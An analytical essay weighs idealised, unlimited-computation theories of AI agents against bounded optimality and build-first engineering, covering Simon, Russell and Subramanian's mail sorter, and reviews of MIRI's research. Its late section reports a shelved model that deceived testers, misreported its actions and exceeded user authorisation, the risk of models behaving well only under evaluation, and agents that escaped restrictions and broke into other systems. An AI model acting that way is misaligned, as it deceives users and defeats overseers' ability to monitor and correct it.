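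Marr warned that researchers who build a large program too early may bury the decisions that would have led to a clean theory under many small implementation details. He also warned that researchers who insist on a clean theory may be looking for something that does not exist. Failing to find one doesn't show whether it exists, because they may be confused about the problem, or the problem may have no simpler description.

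## The case for building resource limits in from the start

Soares and Yudkowsky leave speed and memory for later. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon thought that, for most decisions people face, this leaves out the problem itself. Simon and Schaeffer (1992) wrote in *The game of chess* that the only nontrivial theory of chess is a theory of how to choose moves with limited computing power. With unlimited computing power, Shannon's three rules for working back from the end of the game are the whole theory, but learning them doesn't make anyone a better player. A player can examine a few variations deeply or many briefly, but neither comes close to covering the game tree, so a theory of good play has to explain how to divide the effort.

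According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon also remarked in 1957 that minimax search would have to evaluate more chess positions than there are molecules in the universe. He was presumably counting a position again each time a different game reaches it. Simon asked why anyone should expect everyday problems to be easier than chess if people cannot solve chess exactly.

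### Good decisions and good ways of deciding

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguishes two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits a person's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Suppose someone wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals. The prices and nutrient contents of the foods determine which diet is substantively rational, and an economist can describe that diet without asking how anyone would find it. A theory of procedural rationality is about how to find it. An omniscient being would not need such a theory, because it would know every consequence of the prices as soon as it knew the prices.

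The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With unlimited computation, it can be solved by listing every route and comparing their lengths, but 20 cities already allow about 6 × 10^16 routes. Simon concludes that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient ways to find good routes rather than a theory of the best route.

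Whether people must settle for a good answer instead of the best one depends on whether there is an exact method faster than checking every route. The number of routes alone does not show whether such a method exists. There are infinitely many possible diets, for example, yet a computer can find the cheapest adequate one exactly, using a method called linear programming.

Simon's example from industry is more persuasive. He and three colleagues had to work out how much a factory should produce in each period, when unsold goods carry over into the next. Dynamic programming solves such problems by working back from the final period, much as minimax search works back from the end of a game. It takes so much computation that Simon calls a general dynamic programming algorithm "a non-solution to the real-world decision problem". His group instead assumed that costs follow a quadratic function,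 which made the calculation short. They did not believe this was exactly true, but many real costs are close to quadratic. The assumption also meant that managers needed to forecast only average sales, not how widely sales might vary.

Here the limit on computing shaped the model from the beginning. A theorist with unlimited computing would have had no reason to choose a quadratic. But Simon's group knew the exact method and which part of it required too much computation, so the example does not show that they could have done without that method.

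People who cannot calculate the best answer also satisfice, Simon's term for searching until they find an option that is good enough. Studies found that expert chess players seldom considered as many as 100 branches before moving. They recognised familiar patterns of pieces, remembered what to do about them, and stopped searching when a move met their expectations. In 1976, Simon wrote that every Class A player, a strong amateur, was far better than any chess program. Computers have long since overtaken people, but they too examine only a tiny part of the tree of possible moves.

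Simon expected a theory of such methods to look more like molecular biology, with its long catalogue of mechanisms, than like the elegant laws of motion. If he was right, researchers who insist on a simple account of the ideal may learn little about the methods that work.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Economists and decision theorists usually say that a rational person maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In 1952 the British statistician I. J. Good called this the ordinary principle of rationality and pointed out that applying it takes time and effort. In 1971 he called the ordinary principle type I rationality and distinguished it from type II, which maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. A type II agent therefore stops thinking when the likely gain from further thought is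 too small to justify the effort.

The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that the ordinary principle would require someone offered a bet on a remote digit of π to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the principle could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

People seem to make some allowance for limits on their computation. Evan Russek and colleagues (2025) measured thinking time in over 12 million online chess games. Players spent longer on positions where additional computation was more beneficial, and stronger players did this to a greater degree. A theory of perfect play omits this skill, because a perfect player with unlimited computation never has to decide when to stop thinking.

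But deciding how long to think also takes thought. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), discuss this difficulty for a chess program with a fixed time for each move. On their reading of Good, a type II program would examine the sequence of positions that leads to the best move it could reach in that time. Finding that sequence may be harder than choosing the move. In practice, programs use rough rules for when to stop, and Good proposed a fairly simple one for chess, but such rules are not guaranteed to be the best available.

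### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer do the optimising instead of the agent. The designer chooses a program once, and the agent runs it. The program may contain rules about when to stop thinking, but the agent does not have to justify them at every decision.

Their definition starts with an environment E, which specifies the possible states of the world, how each state and action lead to the next state, and what the agent perceives. A utility function U assigns a number to every possible history of the environment. The machine M can run a finite set of programs, L(M). When M runs a program l in E, a particular history results, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of that history. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V is the average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. A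 program l* is bounded-optimal if

V(l*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E) for every program l in L(M).

A program has bounded optimality if it is the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. Perfect rationality differs only in the set of candidates, which includes every possible rule for turning perceptions into actions, even rules that no program on that machine could carry out in time.

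In tournament chess, a program that searches to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but its clock would run out first and it would lose. Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational because it returns the action that would have been right when it began to deliberate. They suggest that a chess program of this kind might take 10^50 times too long, and Shannon's figures imply an even longer time. Their definition of bounded optimality penalises the program because it treats the clock as part of the environment. Bounded optimality therefore drops both the assumption of unlimited computation and Shannon's assumption that the board waits while the program computes.

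Limits can also change which action is right. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play a fixed number of rounds. Unlimited reasoners will defect in the last round, since they can't be punished later. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round, so the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players with limited memory. If each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an equilibrium exists in which they mostly cooperate. Running the unlimited analysis on a faster computer would not reveal this equilibrium, because the analysis would still conclude that both players defect.

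### Sorting letters before the next one arrives

Russell and Subramanian illustrate bounded optimality with a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine must act before the next letter arrives, or it jams. Its program contains several procedures for reading postcodes, each with a known running time and an expected quality. The program runs them in a fixed order, and when a signal warns that the next letter is coming, it uses the answer from the best procedure that has finished.

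If the designer knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, the solution is simply to run the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but a fixed penalty for every second, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time. The problem is more interesting when the arrival time is uncertain.

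In one example, a program has three procedures. The fast one needs 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, the medium one needs 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the slow one needs 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds. If the program runs the fast procedure and then the medium one, they finish after 2 and 7 seconds. There is a 50% chance that the letter arrives between those times, when the program has only the fast answer, and a 30% chance that it arrives later, when the medium answer is ready. The expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

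| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium | 2 and 7 | 0.25 |
| Fast, then slow | 2 and 9 | 0.21 |

Adding the slow procedure after the medium one makes no difference, because the slow one would finish too late. Russell and Subramanian give "fast, then medium" as an optimal program, and the medium procedure alone does equally well.

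With unlimited computing, all three procedures would finish at once and the program should always use the slow one. On the real machine, running the slow procedure alone is a mistake, and the designer has to decide which order to run the procedures in. An unbounded analysis would correctly identify the most accurate procedure, but it would not cover the choice of order.

In a larger test, Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run. They assumed that accuracy rises with running time t as 1 − e^(−0.9t), which gives 59% after one second, 83% after two and 99% after five. The program could also send a letter to a reject bin, which was better than misreading it. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. In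 a separate test, the sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less regular, because a program that already has a quick answer loses less when a letter comes early. The accuracy curve is an assumption, so these figures are weak evidence of what a post office would gain.

Russell and Subramanian proved that some optimal sequence always runs its procedures in order of increasing quality. With 40 networks, that still leaves 2^40, or about a trillion, possible sequences, but dynamic programming finds the best one without checking them all. It takes roughly n²L steps, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time. With running times in whole seconds, this comes to about a million steps.

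They also allowed for procedures that the machine's designers must learn from examples. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with its running time, and each estimate of quality is within δ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ. A designer can therefore get close to the best program without knowing the exact quality of its procedures.

### Allowing for a faster machine

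A program that is exactly optimal on one machine may no longer be optimal if the machine gets a little more memory. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, in sufficiently complex environments, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any other program does on the original machine.

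In their worst-case version, V*(l, M, n) is the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀,

where kM is the same machine running k times faster. The same k has to work against every rival. They speed up the machine, instead of allowing the program k times as long, because these programs decide for themselves when to stop. For a problem where only a correct answer counts and an earlier one is better, the definition reduces to the usual standard for algorithms, which ignores constant factors in running time.

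The looser standard lets a designer build one program for many kinds of deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. Suppose a rival program has an answer ready at time t. The first program in the series designed for a deadline of at least t has a deadline below 2t. The deadlines up to and including that one total less than 4t, so a machine four times faster will have an equally good answer by time t.

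In the small example above, this series runs the fast procedure twice and then the slow one. On the faster machine, the three runs finish after 0.5, 1 and 2.75 seconds, and the expected quality is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. A program designed for the faster machine would reach only about 0.58, so the designer loses little by not knowing the deadline in advance.

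The definition sets no limit on the constant k. For a game of fixed size, such as ordinary chess, a large enough k would allow even exhaustive search to finish before the clock ran out. Russell and Subramanian say that they would be satisfied with an asymptotically optimal program "unless k were enormous", but for chess, only this remark, which is not part of the formal definition, separates a practical program from Shannon's perfect player.

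### Is efficiency only an engineering matter?

The habit of ignoring constant factors comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. For a problem of size n, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps when n is 100, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. At a billion steps a second, the second method would take 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster would let it handle problems only about ten units larger in the same time. Ordinary hardware improvements don't remove the difference between the two methods, so a theorist can study it without knowing what machine people will use.

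The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommends complexity theory to philosophers in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Philosophers already pay attention to Gödel and Turing, but Aaronson observes that complexity researchers may see that earlier work as a warm-up for the big questions about computation. Complexity theory has since produced new kinds of mathematical proof, theoretical foundations for machine learning, and public-key cryptography, which relies on limits to an attacker's computing power. The essay opens with a remark by Turing, who thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact, an ability that Simon's omniscient being does have.

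If Aaronson is right, a theorist who assumes unlimited computing discards more than engineering detail. The assumption treats a method that needs 10,000 steps and one that needs 10^30 as equally good, although only the first can solve the problem on a real computer. But he also says that complexity theory offers useful perspectives on philosophical problems without dissolving them, and that it leaves some puzzles untouched and introduces others. His case supports studying efficiency as a fundamental question, but it does not establish that every inquiry should begin there.

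Some readers of Soares's 2015 post thought that starting with unlimited computation misdirected attention. One, as mentioned earlier, blamed this assumption for the diamond-maker's trouble with changing models of physics. Cannell gave another example, simulating an infinite universe. Someone who imagines enormous computing power will think about how to calculate everything in that universe. A practical program, like some video games, calculates only what an observer is about to see, so the amount of work need not depend on the size of the world. This way of avoiding work solves the problem, but someone with unlimited computing has no reason to look for it.

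Another commenter, who favoured bounded rationality, wanted safety guarantees that explicitly refer to resources. For example, a theorem might state that as an agent gains speed and memory, it becomes less certain that it has understood its goals, and acts more cautiously until it receives more training. Engineers could use such a theorem to predict how a system would behave at each stage of its growth, whereas an analysis of an agent with infinite resources applies only to a stage that no system reaches. The commenter had no such theorem, and acknowledged that it would require an account of how an agent should act when unsure of its goals, which nobody on either side of the discussion could supply.

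### What bounded optimality leaves open

Someone who prefers to start with unlimited computing can reply that a definition of the best program is of little use without a way to find it. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with eight megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits, which can hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs. That is roughly 10^20,000,000, far more than the 10^120 variations in Shannon's chess tree. One or more of these programs would do best at tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they can't yet say which.

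A designer with unlimited computing could find the best program by brute force, running every program against a model of the expected opponents and keeping the one with the best results. This is an unbounded solution to the problem of designing a bounded agent. Bounded optimality limits the machine that runs the program but not the designer who looks for it, so in this respect its definition is as idealised as Shannon's. Russell and Subramanian found an efficient method for the mail sorter only because its programs were short lists of ready-made procedures. They expected strict optimality to be hard to achieve with a wider choice of programs.

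Even if a search succeeded, the result might be hard to understand. Russell and Subramanian thought that the details of optimal designs could be "rather arcane" and that learning would play a large part in discovering them. Someone who wanted a better mail sorter would not mind this, but Soares wants to know why a powerful system works before anyone relies on it. A proof that a program scores at least as high as any other does not explain what the program does.

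The definition also requires a clear statement of the task. This is the utility function, which comes from outside and, in Russell and Subramanian's words, "defines the problem to be solved by the designer". They could write one down for the mail sorter: 1 for the right bin, 0 for the wrong one, and something in between for a rejected letter. For Soares's diamond-maker, the function would have to measure diamond, and nobody knew how to write such a measure. The program would not have to contain the function, but the designer could not compare programs without it, and limiting the computer's memory does not help to define it.

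These replies show that researchers need to define a task before they can find the best program for it, but not that they should ignore resources while defining it. From the start, the mail sorter problem included both the value of a correct answer and the time available to produce it. Leaving out the time limit would have produced the wrong program.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted the field to establish what a program could do in principle before asking what it could do in practice. Russell and Subramanian concede that he was probably right about the field's early years. They doubt that the resulting designs are good starting points in the search for bounded-optimal programs, but they call this belief unproven. A simple design that gives the right answer on an unlimited machine might need only shortcuts to become practical, or it might have to be replaced by a different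 kind of program.

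## The case for building working systems first

Soares and Yudkowsky want a procedure for a machine with unlimited computation before anyone writes a practical program, and Russell and Subramanian want the best program defined before anyone looks for it. Engineers have often worked in the opposite order, building something that runs, finding out where it fails, and leaving the explanation for later. The argument for this order is that a theorist without a working system to examine has to guess which features of the problem matter.

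### Steam engines and Carnot's limit

Thomas Newcomen built his first successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The engine burned a lot of coal because each jet also cooled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to reheat. James Watt noticed this waste while repairing a model of the engine. His 1769 patent covered a separate condenser, a second vessel where the steam could cool while the cylinder stayed hot.

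Neither man had a theory of how much work heat can do. Sadi Carnot supplied one in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), 112 years after Newcomen's engine. Carnot imagined a frictionless engine that takes in heat at one temperature, gives it out at a lower one, and can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold side to the hot side. He argued that no engine working between the same two temperatures could get more work from the same heat. If one could, its owner could use part of its output to drive Carnot's engine backwards, return all the heat to the hot side, and still have work left over.

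Carnot thought of heat as a substance that passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes over a mill wheel. This was wrong, but around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rebuilt the argument without it. In its modern form, the largest fraction of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Newcomen's steam was at about 100 °C, or 373 K. If the cold side is at 30 °C, or 303 K, the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Newcomen's engines achieved roughly 1%.

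Carnot's ideal engine came too late to help anyone invent the steam engine, but it was still useful. Engineers in Cornwall had already found that high-pressure steam saved coal, and Carnot explained that this was because such steam is hotter, which raises the limit on efficiency. At 180 °C the limit is 33%. He also showed that replacing steam with air or alcohol vapour could not raise the limit by itself. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine that followed Carnot's cycle, though he had to give up much of the plan before his engine ran.

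Carnot's engine is as impractical as Shannon's perfect chess player. Heat flows without waste only between bodies at almost the same temperature, so the ideal engine would have to run infinitely slowly and deliver no power. But engineers can calculate its efficiency from two temperatures and compare a real engine with it, whereas nobody can calculate the perfect player's move to grade a real one. Carnot also knew what to idealise because he had a century of engines to study, while the researchers in Yudkowsky's dialogue about rockets had to choose their simplifications without having seen a spacecraft.

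This is a single case, and it supports building first as clearly as Turing's work on computation supports starting with theory. Newcomen and Watt could also try again after a failure. A poor engine wasted coal, and a burst boiler could kill people, but engineers could then build a stronger one. Soares and Yudkowsky recommend theory for situations in which they expect no second attempt.

### The 2016 review of MIRI's research

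In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to judge whether MIRI's theoretical work was worth funding. MIRI submitted the five papers or results it considered its best from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to check. The fifth concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

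Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety. The fifth result, on logical induction, was unpublished and confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

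Soares had forecast the reviews, and he published his forecasts and his replies to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

| Paper | Subject | Soares's forecast that an outside reviewer would call it good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | A proof system that reasons about its own proofs | 10% | Technically impressive |
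| *Optimal Predictors* | Approximate answers to hard computations | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities that respect logical relations between claims | 20% | Not an important result |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Learning patterns when results arrive late | 8% | Not an important result |

Soares was right to expect little enthusiasm, but the paper that most impressed its reviewer was one he had rated among the less promising. He had also said he would be surprised if anyone called the paper on delays incorrect. One outside reviewer found gaps in its proofs and wrote that nobody could confirm it was valid as written, though it could probably be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

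Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. Reviewers generally found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and they thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

Most of the advisors did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy's staff expected safety work to succeed best in close contact with the latest machine learning, and they worried that only one recent recruit at MIRI had much hands-on experience of it.

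Even so, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It called its judgement of the work's relevance particularly tentative, because few people were qualified to judge it and MIRI had studied the risks for years when hardly anyone else did. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest of the four advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. A commenter later pointed out that the advisors might be biased, because all four either came from machine learning or favoured safety methods based on it.

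### What the reviewers wanted instead

One reviewer complained that an algorithm that searches through all possible proofs takes exponential time and would become unmanageable before it produced reasonable probabilities. Soares accepted the point about running time but replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms at that stage. Existing ideals of prediction, such as Solomonoff induction, are uncomputable, so a method that any computer could finish, however slowly, counted as progress.

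One advisor cited double Q-learning as an example of the kind of research he or she preferred. Q-learning is a popular way to train a program by reward, in which the program learns to estimate how good its situation is. Researchers found that these estimates were systematically too high, so they developed double Q-learning, a variant that corrected the error and then improved the performance of modern systems built on neural networks. The working method came first, and its observed failure gave theorists a definite problem to solve. The advisor saw a possible parallel with overconfidence in a reasoning system.

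Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI's help. He traced the disagreement to two other beliefs. He thought that without a principled understanding of how a very capable system reasons, aligning it (making it pursue what people want) would be much harder than the advisors supposed. He also thought that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI people built first. If he was wrong about the second, even a sound theory might be finished only after everyone had adopted a different kind of AI.

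One reviewer expected real agents to use rules of thumb and thought the logical obstacles would therefore disappear. Soares answered that an approximation to something that doesn't work will probably not work well either. His reply is somewhat persuasive against the hope that imprecision alone will remove a paradox, but a rule of thumb need not approximate any ideal procedure. Watt's condenser worked even though he didn't think of it as an approximation to Carnot's engine.

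When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative". It added that the two papers on logical uncertainty that reviewers had found unimportant led directly to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. According to Soares, the papers were interesting in relation to each other because simple brute-force methods for their two aims did not fit together, and the effort to combine them produced the more general result.

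The following year, a well-regarded machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety reviewed the work on logical induction very positively. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy (2017), in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support*, recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years. It now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, but the balance of its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical. The episode shows that reviewers can undervalue a theory when they see its parts separately. It does not answer the objection about relevance, because excellent mathematics can still have no application to the AI systems people build.

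### Dewey's search for a precedent

In 2017, Dewey published a personal assessment of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, without considering efficiency. He agreed with much of MIRI's case. He thought existing ideals were unsatisfying, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should worry about any advanced system they could not describe well enough to trust.

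His main reservation was that he could find no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one, or to design a system that avoided the problem. Solomonoff induction and AIXI (Hutter's definition of an ideal agent) were the closest work, and neither seemed to have been applicable. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. He acknowledged that the lack of precedents might only mean that too few people had tried.

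Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other safety research. Taking the other research into account, he lowered the figure to about 10%. He still wanted some of the work to continue, because few other funders would support it and even a 10% chance was worth something.

He preferred methods that train a system to reason as people do, using examples of human reasoning or human approval of each step. Such a system could pick up rules of thumb and sanity checks that nobody had formalised, and it would not need a perfect model of human values. Christiano had argued that a machine with even a vague understanding of people could infer that they would not approve of it killing them, and that a machine that starts near the right interpretation will ask questions and accept correction.

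This proposal also partly answers Soares's worry about unforeseen mistakes. Dewey expected that if a lack of theory exposed designers to many such mistakes, some would appear in early systems, where researchers could notice them and work out which theory they needed. Q-learning followed this pattern. Dewey conceded that some failures would not appear early, such as those of a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. The whole dispute depends on how many dangerous failures are of this kind, and he had no way to measure that.

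Soares replied by comparing the mistakes he feared to a choice that the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. This seemed minor, but it was still causing security holes decades later. He did not expect most flawed AI projects to end in catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system would not work, or that its makers would easily see that it was misaligned but fail to correct it in any reasonable time. He also thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that the field already used, and he offered Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful theory.

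### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

Dewey could find no successful precedent, and Richard Ngo suggested why there might never be one. According to Issa Rice's wiki, Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for a view he thought was common among people who favour MIRI's approach. A physicist can define momentum exactly and prove theorems about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole body, the genes and the environment. Realists about rationality expect intelligence to be like momentum, but Ngo expected it to be more like fitness, since human minds and neural networks, the only good examples available, are both messy.

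Ngo did not count brute-force definitions such as AIXI as evidence for realism. In his view, they describe intelligence only in the sense that physics describes biology. The description may be complete, but it is not the simple and powerful theory a biologist wants. This objection goes beyond the slowness of the algorithms, because if he was right, someone could find an unbounded solution and still know little about how any practical mind works.

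Marr had raised the same possibility about protein folding, and it is equally hard to settle here. Ngo presented his essay mainly as an explanation of his position and offered few arguments for it. By 2020 he preferred to describe the disagreement as being about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the particular systems that might be dangerous. He has since come to hold a view very close to the realism he once doubted.

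Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that people on both sides were often defending or attacking different claims. They distinguish four:

- The research has some value for safety, whether or not other research has more.
- People must become less confused about agents before they can align them, even if no exact theory results.
- An exact theory would let people build at least one safe agent from the ground up.
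- An exact theory would let people predict the behaviour of any agent, however its makers produced it.

The claim about confusion does not require realism in Ngo's sense. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher quoted by Rice and Manheim, did not think there was a true rationality, or even a true notion of intelligence, out in the world. He worked on the theory of agents because he was still confused about what people use such words to describe, and he thought safety work was fairly hopeless while he was confused. Critics answer that experiments with machine learning also reduce confusion. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, also argues that an inexact theory supports too few further steps of reasoning to be useful for building systems. Some critics say that an exact theory does not exist, and others, including Dewey on Rice and Manheim's reading, say that it would not help.

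Some of these claims depend more than others on the theory coming before powerful agents. A recipe for building a safe agent from the ground up is of little use if companies have already built powerful agents by another method and do not want to start again. A theory that covers any agent would apply to those systems too. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who defended this ambition, but the independent researcher John Wentworth did. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which physicists use to predict the behaviour of bulk matter, although in principle they could calculate it from the laws governing its particles. Statistical mechanics grew out of the study of heat, well after the first engines were built, and a general theory of agents could likewise be worth having even if it came after the first powerful ones.

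### Trained assistants as a test

In 2015 Soares wrote that nobody could specify a beneficial AI, even by brute force. No one has yet written a definition of beneficial behaviour that an unlimited computer could use to choose its actions. But companies have trained language models on human writing and human judgements without first having to define a good answer, and people around the world use the resulting assistants to write, program and answer questions.

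People can therefore build very useful AI without first solving the problem on an unlimited machine. It is less clear whether they have built what Soares meant. A program that solves the problem on a real computer also solves it on an unlimited one, so the makers of a reliably beneficial assistant would already have an unbounded solution, which they found by training, without understanding it. Anyone who says that no such solution exists must deny that today's assistants are reliably beneficial.

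There is good evidence for the denial. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had fallen short of its safety and alignment standards. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves "a trade-off". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved at persisting when a task became hard.

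Someone who favours building first can count this as a success, because OpenAI's staff measured a fault in a working system and kept the system from the public without a general theory of agents. The company had already developed other safeguards in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which covers a released model, describes monitoring everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

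But the fault the testers found was deception, which, unlike a steam engine's wasteful use of coal, makes tests themselves less trustworthy. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that a clean test result would be weaker evidence of safety if future systems could behave well during an evaluation and dangerously afterwards.

Testing also did not prevent every failure in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents at OpenAI escaped their restrictions in May, soon reached the internet, and by July were breaking into other companies' systems. These incidents support both MIRI's claim that training does not produce reliable alignment and Dewey's expectation that failures would appear while people could still study them. Deciding between the two sides would require evidence of what happens when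 a system too capable to correct fails for the first time, and neither side has that evidence yet.

The events provide even less evidence about whether theory would have done better. The trained assistants and their faults show how far developers got without a specification, but no one has built a comparably capable system from a theory of ideal agents to compare them with.

### MIRI's verdict on its own programme

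MIRI's leaders no longer expect their technical research to succeed in time. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* quotes a 2024 statement in which MIRI described itself as "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results" soon enough to matter. In its appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) says that it focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022 and has since turned to warning the public about the race to build superintelligent AI. The autumn 2026 posts listed on its website are mostly about policy and public debate.

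MIRI says more bluntly that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the alignment problem is not on track to be solved before the leading companies succeed. A colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky explained that the two thought the research had produced results, but too slowly for the time left, and that some MIRI researchers were continuing with it. Soares and Yudkowsky have not concluded that starting with the ideal was a mistake, and they don't think that companies which started with working systems have solved the problem.

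Their judgement is nevertheless close to that of Open Philanthropy's advisors, who said in 2016 that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning delivered transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning has produced the agents that worry MIRI, and the theory is unfinished. Someone choosing a method has to consider how long it will take as well as whether it could work, and the advisors judged the timing better than MIRI did.

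Research of this kind continues on a smaller scale. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a participant reported that researchers who had left MIRI still had no new institution and were mostly applying for funding individually. Others have started over from a different ideal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts, one that generates causal theories to explain what it observes and one that uses those theories to answer questions. Ideally, both would handle uncertainty exactly as Bayesian probability requires. The system is meant to have no goals of its own and to distinguish whether a statement is true from whether a person would say it.

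## What it took to get from perfect chess to practical chess

Soares uses the history of chess to support starting with unlimited computation, so it matters what programmers still had to work out between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue's victory 47 years later, and how much they owed to Shannon's perfect player. Chess programs improved gradually. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program dates from about 1957 and probably played like a human beginner. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the rating of the best program rises fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018.

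These ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points. A beginner is rated about 800, the grandmaster title requires 2500, and Kasparov's highest rating was 2851.

### Shannon's plan for a practical program

For his practical program, Shannon suggested an evaluation function that scores each side separately and subtracts Black's score from White's. A side's score is

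200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M.

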